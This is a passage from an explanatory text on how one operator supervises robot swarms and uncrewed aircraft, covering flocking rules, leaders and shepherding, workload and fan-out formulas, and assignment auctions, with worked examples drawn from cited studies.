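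In a trial under favourable conditions, three operators and eight real robots completed all eight tasks in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres. A motion-capture system, which tracks reflective markers on each robot, helped the robots locate themselves, so the trial largely avoided the problem that had kept Northrop Grumman's robots out of buildings. Chen and colleagues' system also assumes an unbroken connection. They tested language models up to GPT-5. Newer models would probably make fewer planning mistakes, and might even catch gaps in the rules if asked to look for them.

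### An F-22 pilot and an uncrewed jet

In October 2026 the US Air Force tried this kind of command between two jets in flight. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, an uncrewed aircraft from Anduril. Software on board the YFQ-44A interpreted and carried out the directives in real time, performing manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. In its announcement the Air Force called the pilot a "quarterback", after the player who calls the plays in American football.

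Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force did not disclose which manoeuvres and combat tasks the pilot ordered, or any details of the software. An earlier test gives some idea of what the orders may have been. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) describes an F-22 pilot telling a different uncrewed jet to adjust its waypoints, fly combat air patrols and carry out simulated attacks on threats. A patrol is a typical play, but adjusting a waypoint is close to direct control, so "high-level" may cover quite a range of commands.

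Broad orders suit the F-22 because a pilot who orders an uncrewed aircraft to patrol an area should need to transmit much less than one who steers it. The jet keeps its radio and sensor emissions to a minimum to avoid detection, which has made it hard to communicate even with other crewed aircraft, according to FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight*.

The US Air Force does not delegate everything. When a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, the service emphasised that humans kept oversight of weapon release.

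By November the tests involved several uncrewed aircraft. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that they flew in formation and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range, using software from Shield AI. All of these flights were demonstrations. They show that software can turn a pilot's broad order into manoeuvres, but they do not show whether a pilot fights better with such an aircraft than without one.

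### Where the method breaks

An order can be ambiguous. In Northrop Grumman's system, the play for scanning a building picks whichever building is nearest to the symbol. If the operator drops the symbol between two towers, the drones may scan the south tower when the operator meant the north one. The symbol will still turn green, because the software only checks whether the drones finished the scan. A spoken order such as "check the tower" is just as ambiguous. The software could highlight the chosen tower on the map and let the operator confirm it before the drones move. Shneiderman's camp asks for this kind of preview, and it takes only a second or two as long as the radio works.

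Plans also go out of date. The missing trees at Fort Campbell were a mild case because the operator knew about them and could draw them in. After an explosion, the floor plan on the operator's computer may be badly wrong, and a play that sends robots up the east staircase will fail if the staircase is gone. Chen and colleagues' system can handle some surprises. In the simulation, its preferred plan for putting out a gas fire needed a metal mesh. After a drone had searched for two minutes without finding one, the system switched to a plan that used water, and the drone found some within 35 seconds. This worked because the system allowed for the mesh not being found and had water as a backup. Few planners would think to allow for failures of more basic assumptions, such as that the floor will hold a robot's weight.

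Some situations have no play. At Fort Campbell, drones with low batteries originally landed at any clear spot. The engineers wanted them to return to one place, so they rewrote the landing play, tested it in simulation within two hours and used it the same day with more than 70 drones. Even that is much too slow to help someone in a burning building. Chen and colleagues' language model took about 18 seconds on average to produce new steps, but it can only combine skills that the robots are assumed to have already. The researchers admit that some of these, such as fetching water, may be beyond current robots, because legged machines struggle to handle equipment while moving over rough ground and drones can't carry much.

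When no goal or play fits the situation, the operator has to go back to directing machines individually. In the model plant, one operator watched live video from a legged robot and triggered a "fix" action, and the robot sealed a leaking tank with its foot. This direct control requires a working link and the operator's full attention.

Even calling an ordinary play requires a communications link. In Northrop Grumman's system, one central program turns plays into orders, so nobody can command machines that the program can't reach. Taranta and colleagues plan to fix this by moving the program onto the robots. Until then, a drone that loses contact inside the north tower can probably finish its current job, but the operator can't give it another.

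## Steering a group through leaders, helpers and parameters

An operator who can't reach a drone by radio may still be able to influence it through the machines around it. In a swarm, each robot reacts to the neighbours it can sense, so a change in one robot's behaviour spreads to others. The operator can steer one member for the rest to follow, send in a helper that drives the group from outside, or change the rules and surroundings that every member responds to.

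### The flocking rules

Most swarm models build on three rules that Craig Reynolds published in 1987 for animating flocks of birds. Under separation, each member moves away from its neighbours. Under alignment it matches their average velocity, and under cohesion it moves towards their average position. Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, combine the rules in a weighted sum:

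new velocity = old velocity + w_s × separation + w_a × alignment + w_c × cohesion

The weights w_s, w_a and w_c set how much each rule counts. Separation is the sum of pushes of length 1 away from each neighbour. Alignment is the neighbours' average velocity minus the member's own, and cohesion is their average position minus the member's own.

Suppose a drone is flying east at two metres a second, and its only neighbour is ten metres to the north, flying north at the same speed. Writing each quantity as (east, north), separation is (0, −1), alignment is (−2, 2) and cohesion is (0, 10). With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the new velocity is

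(2, 0) + (0, −1) + (−1, 1) + (0, 1) = (1, 1)

so the drone turns north-east. The neighbour does the same sum from its own side and also gets (1, 1). The two now fly together in a direction that nobody chose. An operator who wants a particular direction has to add some influence of their own.

### Leaders

The simplest way to steer a group is to make one robot a leader, which holds the heading the operator gives it and ignores its neighbours. The others don't need to know which robot is the leader, because they include its heading in their averages as they do for any neighbour.

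Suppose a leader holds a compass heading of 90 degrees (east), and two followers, A and B, start at 0 degrees (north). A can sense the leader and B, so in each round it averages its own heading with theirs. B can sense only A, so it averages its own heading with A's.

| Round | Leader | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 40 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 48.3 | 27.5 |
| 17 | 90 | 86.8 | 85.1 |

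B doesn't turn in the first round, because A was still heading north when B took its average. After that, each follower closes a sixth of its remaining gap per round, and B needs 17 rounds to come within five degrees of the leader. If a round takes two seconds, a drone flying at five metres a second covers 170 metres in those 34 seconds. If B could sense the leader as well, both followers would come within five degrees in eight rounds. The operator's influence therefore weakens and slows with every link it passes through.

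Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, proved that all followers eventually converge on the leader's heading under fairly mild conditions. The proof requires that mission time divides into consecutive periods of limited length, and that the links occurring within each period together connect every follower to the leader, directly or through others. The links don't all have to exist at once. For example, follower A might sense the leader only in even rounds, and follower B might sense A only in odd ones.

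However, the theorem takes the links between robots as given, even though the leader's movement can break them. A leader that turns east while its followers are still flying north may move out of range before they turn. The model also leaves out noise and assumes that all robots move at the same speed. Real software has to average headings as vectors, because the model averages them as plain numbers, so two robots heading 1 and 359 degrees, both almost due north, would average 180 and turn south.

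Getting everyone to share one heading is also easier than getting them to do different things. Suppose A and B both sense the leader and each other, and start with the same heading. Their averages will be identical in every round, whatever the leader does, so the operator can never use the leader to send one drone up each staircase. *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*, by Rahmani, Ji and colleagues, relates what leaders can control to symmetries like this one in the network. The operator could break the symmetry by adding a second leader that only A can sense.

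Since followers don't check who is leading, a compromised robot that holds a false heading could pull them off course in the same way.

A controlled robot can repel the others instead of attracting them. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier comparison of such "predators" with leaders. Leaders were better at influencing a coherent flock, while predators could divide it into smaller groups.

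### Helpers and shepherding

A leader can't steer a group that won't follow it. Yadav and colleagues use the term "ungovernable" for groups such as birds near a runway, which can't be programmed. Drones whose radios have failed are similar, but if their collision avoidance still works, another drone could drive them out of a building by flying up behind them.

Strömbom, Mann and colleagues (2014), in *Solving the shepherding problem*, showed that a simple rule can reproduce how sheepdogs steer a herd. The helper collects the animals when they are too spread out and drives them towards the goal once they are together. To collect a stray, the helper goes round behind it and pushes it back towards the group. *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments* notes that switching between collecting and driving makes the helper weave from side to side behind the herd, as real sheepdogs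 do. It also describes an earlier robot that herded live ducks, although the ducks were in a circular enclosure and the goal was always at its edge.

For driving, the helper has to stand on the far side of the group from the goal. Yadav and colleagues calculate its position as

P = C − (R + d)u

C is the centre of the flock and R is the distance from there to its outermost member. The gap d keeps the helper from running into the flock and scattering it. The arrow u has length 1 and points from the centre towards the goal. If the centre is at (0, 0), the goal is at (100, 0), R is 10 metres and d is 5 metres, then u is (1, 0) and the helper stands at (−15, 0). As the flock moves, C changes and the helper follows.

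The flock moves because each member's velocity has a fourth term, a push away from the helper. At a distance d within the helper's range R, the push has strength 1/d − 1/R. With a range of 20 metres, the strength is 0.15 at five metres, 0.05 at ten, and zero at 20 or more.

Collecting has to come before driving because a single stray can put the helper in the wrong place. In this system C is the average of the corners of the flock's outline. Suppose there are four corners, each ten metres from the centre, and the northernmost member wanders out to 60 metres. C then shifts 12.5 metres north and R grows to 47.5. The formula now puts the helper at about (−52, 19), which is 46 metres from the nearest member and much too far away to push any of them. Yadav and colleagues ran into this problem and changed the software to ignore breakaway groups of one or two, but a group of three would still cause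 it.

In their experiment, 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets had 90 seconds at a time to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen. With one interface, they steered the helper directly with a joystick. With the other, each button made the helper perform one action (circle left or right, drive, or stop), and the software worked out the path. Participants penned about 20 agents with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the buttons, at 9.66 against 11.87 on the 21-point NASA-TLX scale.

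Although participants did twice as well when they delegated, 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick. One explained that they "like to have control over the agent at all times". When the researchers asked for an ideal design, 14 participants suggested a mixture of joystick control and delegation.

The difference in scores partly measures how good the software was at herding. The software had the exact position of every agent, while people with the joystick had to judge the flock's shape by eye. Nobody tested the software without a person, so the experiment can't show how much the button-pressers contributed. Yadav and colleagues expected the buttons to help most with loosely bound flocks, which are harder to control, but the benefit did not differ significantly with how loosely the flock was bound. In their discussion, they still write that the help mattered most for such flocks.

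Conditions were also very favourable, with a flat, empty field, no radio delay in the helper's responses, and nothing hiding any of the agents. On the damaged site, smoke and walls would hide some of the group, and the formula would give the wrong position. The buttons also lacked an equivalent of "look back", the call human shepherds use to send a dog for animals it has left behind, which would have been useful to participants whose flock split. One of them asked for several helpers. *Swarm shepherding using bearing-only measurements* uses several shepherds to guide sheep that start in separate groups. Its shepherds need only the direction of other agents, not their distance, which is more realistic for a robot with just a camera.

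### Changing the rules

An operator can also steer a swarm by changing the weights in its rules. In the example with two drones, separation and cohesion cancelled out at ten metres, because the separation weight divided by the cohesion weight was 1 / 0.1 = 10. Raising the cohesion weight to 0.2 would halve that distance to five metres. In a larger group, the spacing also depends on how many neighbours each drone has, but the operator still needs to broadcast only one number.

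Tight groups are easier to herd. Yadav and colleagues found that participants got more agents into the pen when cohesion was high, whichever interface they used. But a tight group may struggle to get through a narrow gap, so the best level of cohesion can change during a task.

*Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) lets people make this change with one hand. A camera tracks the hand, and a swarm of small robots on a table behaves like a fluid that fills the hand's outline. Opening the hand makes the fluid runny, and closing it makes the fluid thick and dense. Raising the hand spreads the robots out. The physics resembles the flocking rules because viscosity makes neighbouring robots match velocities, as alignment does, and density sets how far apart they stay.

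The first tests of the settings used 16 simulated robots and no human operator. The soft setting got every robot past a set of obstacles in 49 of 50 trials but pushed an object into place in only 18 of 50. The stiff setting got every robot past the obstacles in 35 trials and pushed the object into place in all 50. With the soft setting, the robots spread round the object and some pushed it the wrong way. With the stiff setting, robots caught in corners got left behind.

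Seventeen people then tried the system in virtual reality. The hardest task was to push an object out of the way and then bring all the robots through the gap. All 17 succeeded with the fluid controller, but only 8 did with an existing controller that assigned a robot to each joint of the hand and kept its settings fixed. Workload on the NASA-TLX, which was scored differently than in Yadav and colleagues' study, was 30.3 with the fluid controller and 62.7 with the existing one. On two simpler tasks, which needed only one kind of behaviour, success rates and workload did not differ significantly between the controllers.

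Eguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may come from simply having adjustable settings rather than from the fluid. If so, an ordinary slider for cohesion might work about as well. They also let 88 conference visitors try the system with real robots three centimetres wide. The visitors mostly felt in control, but their most common complaint was the delay between their hand movements and the swarm's response, even though the radio sent new commands ten times a second. This kind of continuous adjustment would be impossible if the link dropped for minutes.

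### Changing the surroundings

The hand's outline works as a virtual boundary, which exists only in software but which the robots respond to. Eguchi and colleagues divide the table into small cells and give each cell a number. Cells in the target area get 0, cells with obstacles get 1, and every free cell gets the average of its four neighbours. A robot outside the target area moves towards lower numbers, and the averaging leaves no low spots where it could get stuck on the way. When the operator moves the outline, the zeros move with it and the robots follow. A no-go zone can work in the same way if the software marks its cells as obstacles.

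This method needs a map and the robots' current positions. A beacon, which needs less information, broadcasts a signal over a limited area, and any robot that comes within range switches to a particular behaviour, such as stopping or moving away. A firefighter could leave one beside a collapsed staircase, and it would still affect drones that arrived later, even if the van had lost contact with every drone.

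Kolling and colleagues compared beacons with selection, a more direct method in which people drew a box round some robots on a screen and chose a behaviour for them. The 32 participants controlled simulated robots that had to find and collect information. With 100 robots, they scored 779 on average using selection and 627 using beacons. A typical beacon command changed the behaviour of 30 robots, compared with 10 for a selection command, and people whose beacon commands affected more robots tended to score lower. Beacons seem to have often redirected robots that were already doing something useful. The result might differ with poor radio contact, because selecting robots requires knowing where they are.

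Larger swarms were harder to control. The researchers varied the number of robots from 50 to 200 but made each robot less capable in the larger swarms, so that every swarm had about the same total capability. Going by their trend lines, people scored about 120 points lower with 200 robots than with 50 when they selected robots, and about 220 points lower when they used beacons. The scores of swarms without an operator did not change significantly.

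A simple autonomous swarm, whose robots wandered at random and stopped to collect any information they found, scored an average of 847 with 100 robots, more than people achieved with either method. Its advantage came from a map with no obstacles. On the maps with obstacles, it scored 695, while people who selected robots scored 719. Kolling and colleagues also tested autonomous swarms whose robots spread out through the rooms by repelling each other, and these beat the human operators on maps with obstacles too. A designer who knows the task in advance may therefore do better to build the right behaviour into the robots, and the case for an operator is strongest when the task could not have been predicted.

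### When to leave the swarm alone

All of these methods take time to work, and a second command can arrive while the swarm is still responding to the first. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that a swarm may do better if the operator waits before giving the next command. By contrast, a robot that works independently is usually assumed to do worse the longer its operator ignores it.

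Waiting before turning can help the leader bring its two followers to a new heading sooner. Suppose the leader has just turned to 90 degrees, A and B are still at 0, and the operator decides that the right heading is 15. If the leader turns to 15 immediately, the followers need 16 rounds to get within one degree of it. If the leader stays at 90 for one round first, A turns to 30 while B stays at 0. The leader then turns to 15. In the next round, A averages 30, 15 and 0, and B averages 0 and 30, so both reach exactly 15 after two rounds in total.

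The numbers in this example are unusually neat, and waiting can also do harm. If the operator had wanted 15 degrees west of north, the extra round would have turned A the wrong way. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment to send a command. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), participants had to redirect a swarm from one formation to another as quickly as possible. They learned to come close to the best timing, and displays of the quantities on which the robots were converging could improve their performance.

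The evidence that waiting helps over a whole mission is weaker. Walker and colleagues had 21 people steer 40 simulated robots round a field in search of targets. Each robot misread every new heading by a random amount, then corrected itself by averaging with its neighbours every two seconds, so each command introduced new errors. Participants gave about 28 commands per mission with an instant link and 18 with a ten-second delay in each direction. The swarm held together better with the delay, apparently because people had to wait to see what their last command had done.

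But participants found fewer targets with the delay, an average of 16.7 against 19.9 without it. The experiment therefore suggests that giving commands less often keeps a swarm together, but it doesn't show that this helps people find more targets, because the delay also meant that they were steering with old information. When the display predicted where the robots would be, participants still gave almost as few commands and found 18.9 targets, which was not significantly different from the result without the delay.

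Walker and colleagues used a number from graph theory to measure how well the swarm held together. They wrote the network as a matrix called the Laplacian, with each robot's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for every pair in contact, and took its second-smallest eigenvalue. This is 1 for three robots in a line, 3 if all three are in contact with each other, and 0 if the swarm has split. The average was 0.084 with the instant link and 0.111 with the delay. Software could monitor this number and warn the operator when it gets close to zero.

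Groups also split for reasons other than frequent commands. Yadav and colleagues saw their flock break up when cohesion was low, and in Eguchi and colleagues' tests the older controller left robots stranded behind obstacles. A split can be hard to notice from the robots' movements alone, because robots that have lost touch with the leader keep averaging their headings with each other and may look orderly while flying the wrong way. Jadbabaie and colleagues proved that even a group without a leader settles on a common heading if its members stay in contact often enough.

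The operator can tell the robots to close up, but this also has a drawback. In Walker and colleagues' experiment, one command made robots move towards neighbours more than three metres away and back off from those closer than 1.5 metres. People who used it often kept the swarm better connected than those who rarely did, but their swarm's heading was further from the one they had ordered, because the shuffling disturbed the averaging. Both groups found about the same number of targets.

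In a later experiment, *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013) found that some human influence helped in spaces full of obstacles and narrow passages, but that beyond a certain point more influence made the swarm perform worse. An operator could leave the timing to software such as Nagavalli and colleagues' algorithm. On the damaged site, though, the software would need data on what the swarm is currently doing, and nobody in the van has that data when the radio fails.

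## How many machines one person can supervise

The operator in the van has sixteen machines and needs about ten seconds to check and correct each one. Whether sixteen is too many depends on how long each machine can work unattended. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) calls this the neglect time (NT), the expected time an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. The interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to restore the robot to peak performance.

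Suppose a drone works acceptably for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. While it works alone, the operator can attend to 90/10 = 9 other drones before coming back to it. With the first drone, that makes ten. In general,

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

To supervise all sixteen machines, the operator would need each of them to last 150 seconds.

If each drone needs 10 seconds of attention out of every 100, one operator can supervise at most ten, and ten would leave no time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the operator should supervise no more than seven drones.

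The formula also assumes that the robots are identical and independent. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can last while the operator deals with all the others. Five of these drones would keep the operator busy only half the time. But adding one ground robot that takes a minute to help would make the team too much for one operator, because a drone might have to wait 100 seconds (40 for the other four drones and 60 for the ground robot) and can only last 90.

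Neglect time can also vary for the same robot. A fire chief who accepts a patchier search has lowered the threshold, which gives the same drones a longer neglect time and a higher fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, point out that slowing a robot down has the same effect, since it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also note that people who don't trust a robot step in much sooner. If the operator checks each drone after 40 seconds when it could have been left for 90, the fan-out drops from ten to five.

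### Waiting time

A machine in trouble rarely gets help immediately. The operator may be busy with another machine, or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

With eight seconds of waiting, the answer for the drones falls from ten to 90/18 + 1 = 6.

Cummings and Mitchell tested how much waiting matters by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the participants changed the plan when something unexpected happened. In the busier of two half-hour sessions, counting the waiting time cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Most of the waiting happened because the operator had not noticed a problem. This kind of waiting averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones queueing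 while the operator dealt with another.

More help from the software didn't always reduce the waiting. One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed problems as they happened. Only three people used each version, so this finding is suggestive at best.

The revised formula wrongly treats waiting time as fixed. Queues get longer as machines are added, so a waiting time measured with four drones will probably be too short for ten. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, also cite data showing that performance per robot declines smoothly as the team grows, rather than collapsing when the team passes the limit.

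Robots can shorten the wait by reporting their own problems. This helped in Sycara and Lewis's simulated search-and-rescue experiments, but operators did worse when they saw one request at a time, in order of arrival, than when they saw the whole list.

### Orders to whole groups

This arithmetic applies when the operator deals with machines one by one. With a play, the operator can command any number of drones with one outline on the map. Sycara and Lewis contrast this with approving targets or helping stuck robots, where the effort grows in proportion to the number of machines. The effort can grow even faster when the operator has to coordinate the machines by hand. If two robots are pushing a box and one pushes its corner too far, the operator has to correct the other, and then the first one again.

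When individual machines need help, the supervisor must again deal with them one by one. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes a swarm in which a single order to survey a building sent five drones, one for each side and one for the roof, with the software picking the nearest suitable ones. But satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, and dozens of drones took off from and returned to the same small area. They blocked each other's paths, and a blocked drone hovered and drained its battery while it looked for another route.

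Suppose an operator supervises a hundred machines, each of which needs 30 seconds of help every 50 minutes. The operator gets two calls a minute, which take up all of their time. Although the play has stretched the neglect time from 90 seconds to 50 minutes, the operator can't take on any more machines.

### The CCAST workload study

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!". It studied CCAST, the other team at the Fort Campbell exercise where Northrop Grumman's operator controlled up to 174 machines. CCAST's commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model, viewed from inside. The commander launched a prepared mission plan, then called further tactics as reports came in.

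The two commanders mostly took turns. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project for four years and used the interface for several hours a week.

A chest strap recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded their speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these readings into an estimate of overall workload from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

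The paper reports that 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates were in the overload range. There were 377 of them, which is actually 3.1%. The reported figure seems to come from dividing by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total, but the error makes no practical difference. The estimates each cover five seconds and are pooled across two people and twelve shifts, so the overload adds up to about half an hour in 17 hours. The percentage does not measure how many missions ran into trouble. Eight of the twelve shifts included some overload. Because of rain, four of the twelve took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated machines.

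The overload also came in bursts. On the day DARPA's guests were watching, the team wanted as many machines as possible in the air, and 16.2% of the estimates in roughly the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. After the guests left, the share fell below 5%. The longest unbroken spell of overload in the whole study lasted four minutes and 15 seconds.

That spell came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the commander struggled to get orders through to 30 simulated machines. Thirty is a small number for this system, so swarm size can't have been the main problem. On the visitors' day, the commander was overloaded while freeing blocked machines and working out which ones were still active. One commander felt "red lined" when picking machines by hand. One order was to launch only simulated drones, and choosing a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew.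 The same commander described "flying blind" when the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date. Both commanders said colleagues talking to them added to the load.

These are mostly the exceptions in which the commander's workload again grows with each added machine. A commander can give one order if the software can be left to choose the machines, but otherwise has to inspect each machine before using it.

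The workload estimates are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so for visual workload, probably a large part of this job, the researchers used an average from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter failed on every shift. Stress raises the heart rate, which seems to have pushed some estimates too high. At one point the software rated a commander who was hardly moving as physically overloaded. The commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the software's.

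The two expert commanders showed that the job is possible, at least with printed markers as targets and a crew to change the batteries. Their results don't show how many other people could do it, how long the training would take, or how a firefighter would cope. As developers, the commanders also knew why their system was misbehaving, and one of them repaired a display fault in the middle of a shift. The "100" in the title includes simulated machines. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 different real machines in the first 35 minutes, and the count reached 103 only after simulated ones joined. The simulated machines were easier to look after because they never blocked each other.

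On the last shift, the two commanders ran the swarm together and divided the town between them. One said this lowered their workload, but the other said it added work because they had to keep explaining their actions and work out whose orders had caused what near the boundary. A second operator in the van might therefore help less than expected from headcount alone.

### When the swarm changes size

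The number of machines rarely stays the same for a whole mission, since batteries run down and replacements arrive. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect workload. In two studies, one with 16 participants and one with 18, people watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

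The first study used between 4 and 20 drones and changed the number by two at a time. Compared with when the number had stayed constant, people tended to rate their workload the same or higher just after a decrease, and the same or lower just after an increase. Accuracy hardly changed. The second study used jumps of 4 to 16 drones. The workload pattern was still there with jumps of four, weakened at eight and was gone at twelve. By then accuracy had begun to change, falling after large increases and improving after large decreases.

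Hunt and colleagues conclude that effort lingers after a small reduction and that a large jump "shocks" people into a fresh start. They suggest that designers could use large changes for this purpose, but that seems premature. They had hypothesized that larger jumps would move workload further from the baseline, and the ratings showed the opposite. The pattern may also have a simpler explanation. Someone who sees 14 drones after 16 may just give about the same rating as last time, which would look like lingering workload after a decrease and like easing in after an increase. A jump of twelve drones is too obvious for people to repeat their last rating in this way.

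The task also involved only monitoring, with nobody giving the drones orders or rescuing one, and Hunt and colleagues accept that software could do most of this monitoring. If two drones were lost, the operator in the van would have to decide who covers their part of the search, which may be more work than watching them was.

### Supervising on top of another job

CCAST's commanders only had to run the swarm during a shift, whereas a fighter pilot with uncrewed wingmen must also fly an aircraft and watch for the enemy. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the US Air Force's acquisition office, warned that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the aircraft and sensors are connected. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that it is unclear how many drones the Air Force expects each pilot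 to manage, and that earlier proposals ranged from three to eight.

Fan-out gives a rough idea of the problem. If each uncrewed jet needed 10 seconds of attention in every 100, like the drones in the first example, three would take 30% of the pilot's time and eight would take 80%, leaving too little for any pilot to fly and fight. The real figures may be much better, since these jets respond to broad orders, but Cropsey gave no measurements. He wants the pilot's decisions to be as intuitive as using a phone. That would shorten each interaction, though the pilot would still have to notice when a jet needs one.

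The same applies to the firefighters on the damaged site. A drone that needs a decision from a firefighter takes some of their attention away from the fire.

### Too little to do

Supervisors can also have too little work. Cummings and Mitchell explain that people lose track of a situation when they are bored or complacent as well as when they are overloaded, and can then take seconds to minutes to notice a problem. In their experiment, they counted time as lost awareness only if a drone needed help and the participant wasn't doing anything else. Lost awareness, the largest source of waiting, therefore occurred while people were free to act. Boredom can't be the whole explanation, because these periods were longer in the busier session, when there was more to keep track of.

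The most automated version of the software armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the participant objected within 30 seconds. Even with this version, waiting cut the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person could supervise, by 36%.

Making machines more autonomous may therefore raise fan-out less than the formula predicts. Suppose better software doubles the drones' neglect time to 180 seconds, but the operator becomes less attentive and the average wait grows from 8 seconds to 26. The fan-out is still 180/(10 + 26) + 1 = 6.

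Adams and colleagues recorded no underload, but their method may have been unable to detect it. During the shift with two commanders, the software estimated one commander's workload at about 36, well above the underload threshold of 25, while that commander was just waiting for the other to launch the plan. Software that gives idle operators more to do would have missed this commander.

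## Dividing tasks between people and machines

Assigning tasks also takes up an operator's attention, so designers often leave it to software. Northrop Grumman's drones bid for places to scan, and an optimiser assigned the steps in Chen and colleagues' simulated chemical plant. Both programs addressed a version of the mathematical assignment problem.

### The assignment problem

A team has members and tasks, and giving a task to a member has a cost, such as minutes or battery charge. Write c_ij for the cost of giving task j to member i. Let x_ij be 1 if member i gets task j and 0 if not. The aim is to choose the x's that minimise

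total cost = Σ c_ij x_ij

added up over every pair of a member and a task. In the simplest version, each task goes to exactly one member and each member takes at most one task. Other constraints can rule out particular pairs by fixing their x at 0, for example because firefighters mustn't walk on an unstable roof.

Suppose the operator in the van has a drone and a ground robot free, and wants to search a roof and a street. The costs are:

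| | Roof | Street |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 2 | 1 |
| Ground robot | 10 | 3 |

Suppose a drone needs 1 unit of effort to reach the street and 2 to reach the roof, while a ground robot needs 3 for the street and 10 for the roof. Choosing the lowest-effort pair first sends the drone to the street and leaves the roof to the robot, for a total of 11. The best assignment sends the drone to the roof and the robot to the street, for a total of 5, because the drone's effort rises by only 1 while the robot's falls by 7.

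Sixteen machines can be assigned to sixteen tasks in about 21 trillion ways, but software doesn't have to check them all. Modern versions of the Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, find the best assignment in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the team's size.

Without the limit of one task each, one drone could search the street and then the roof at a cost of only 3. Allowing members to take several tasks in a row makes the problem much harder, though, because the cost of a task can then depend on where the member has just been.

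### Auctions with rising prices

An auction can also find the better answer. *Auction Algorithms*, by Bertsekas, describes a method he first proposed in 1979, in which members bid for tasks and each bid raises a task's price. Bidders need values instead of costs, so we subtract each cost from 12. The roof is worth 10 to the drone and 2 to the robot, and the street is worth 11 to the drone and 9 to the robot.

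All prices start at zero. A member without a task picks the one with the highest value after subtracting its price, and raises that price by

v − w + ε

where v is what the best task is worth to the member after the price, w is the same for its second-best task, and ε is a small extra amount, here 0.25.

The drone bids first. It prefers the street, by 11 to 10, so it raises the street's price to 1.25 and takes it. The street is now worth 9 − 1.25 = 7.75 to the robot and the roof is worth 2, so the robot raises the street's price by 6, to 7.25, and takes the street from the drone. At that price the street is worth only 3.75 to the drone, so it bids for the roof instead. Everyone now has a task and the auction ends, at a total cost of 5. The robot had no good alternative to the street, so it raised the price enough to make the drone switch to the roof.

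Bertsekas proves that the value of the final assignment is within nε of the best possible value, where n is the number of members. If all the values are whole numbers and ε is below 1/n, as in this example, the assignment is the best possible.

Without the extra amount ε, the auction can go on forever. Suppose three drones compete for two rooms that are each worth 100 to all of them, while a third room is worth nothing. When both good rooms offer a drone equal value, v = w, so it takes one without raising the price. The drone it displaced then does the same, and the cycle repeats. With ε at 0.25 the auction ends, but only after a "price war" of about 400 bids, in which the prices slowly rise to 100. *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions* (Bertsekas, 2023) discusses two remedies. One is to run the auction with a large ε first and then repeat it with smaller ones,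 starting from the prices already reached. The other is to detect a deadlocked group of bidders and resolve the conflict for all of them together.

Bidders can even act on outdated prices, which helps when the radio is slow. But something has to keep track of the prices, and if that is a computer in the van, the auction stops whenever the link drops.

### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

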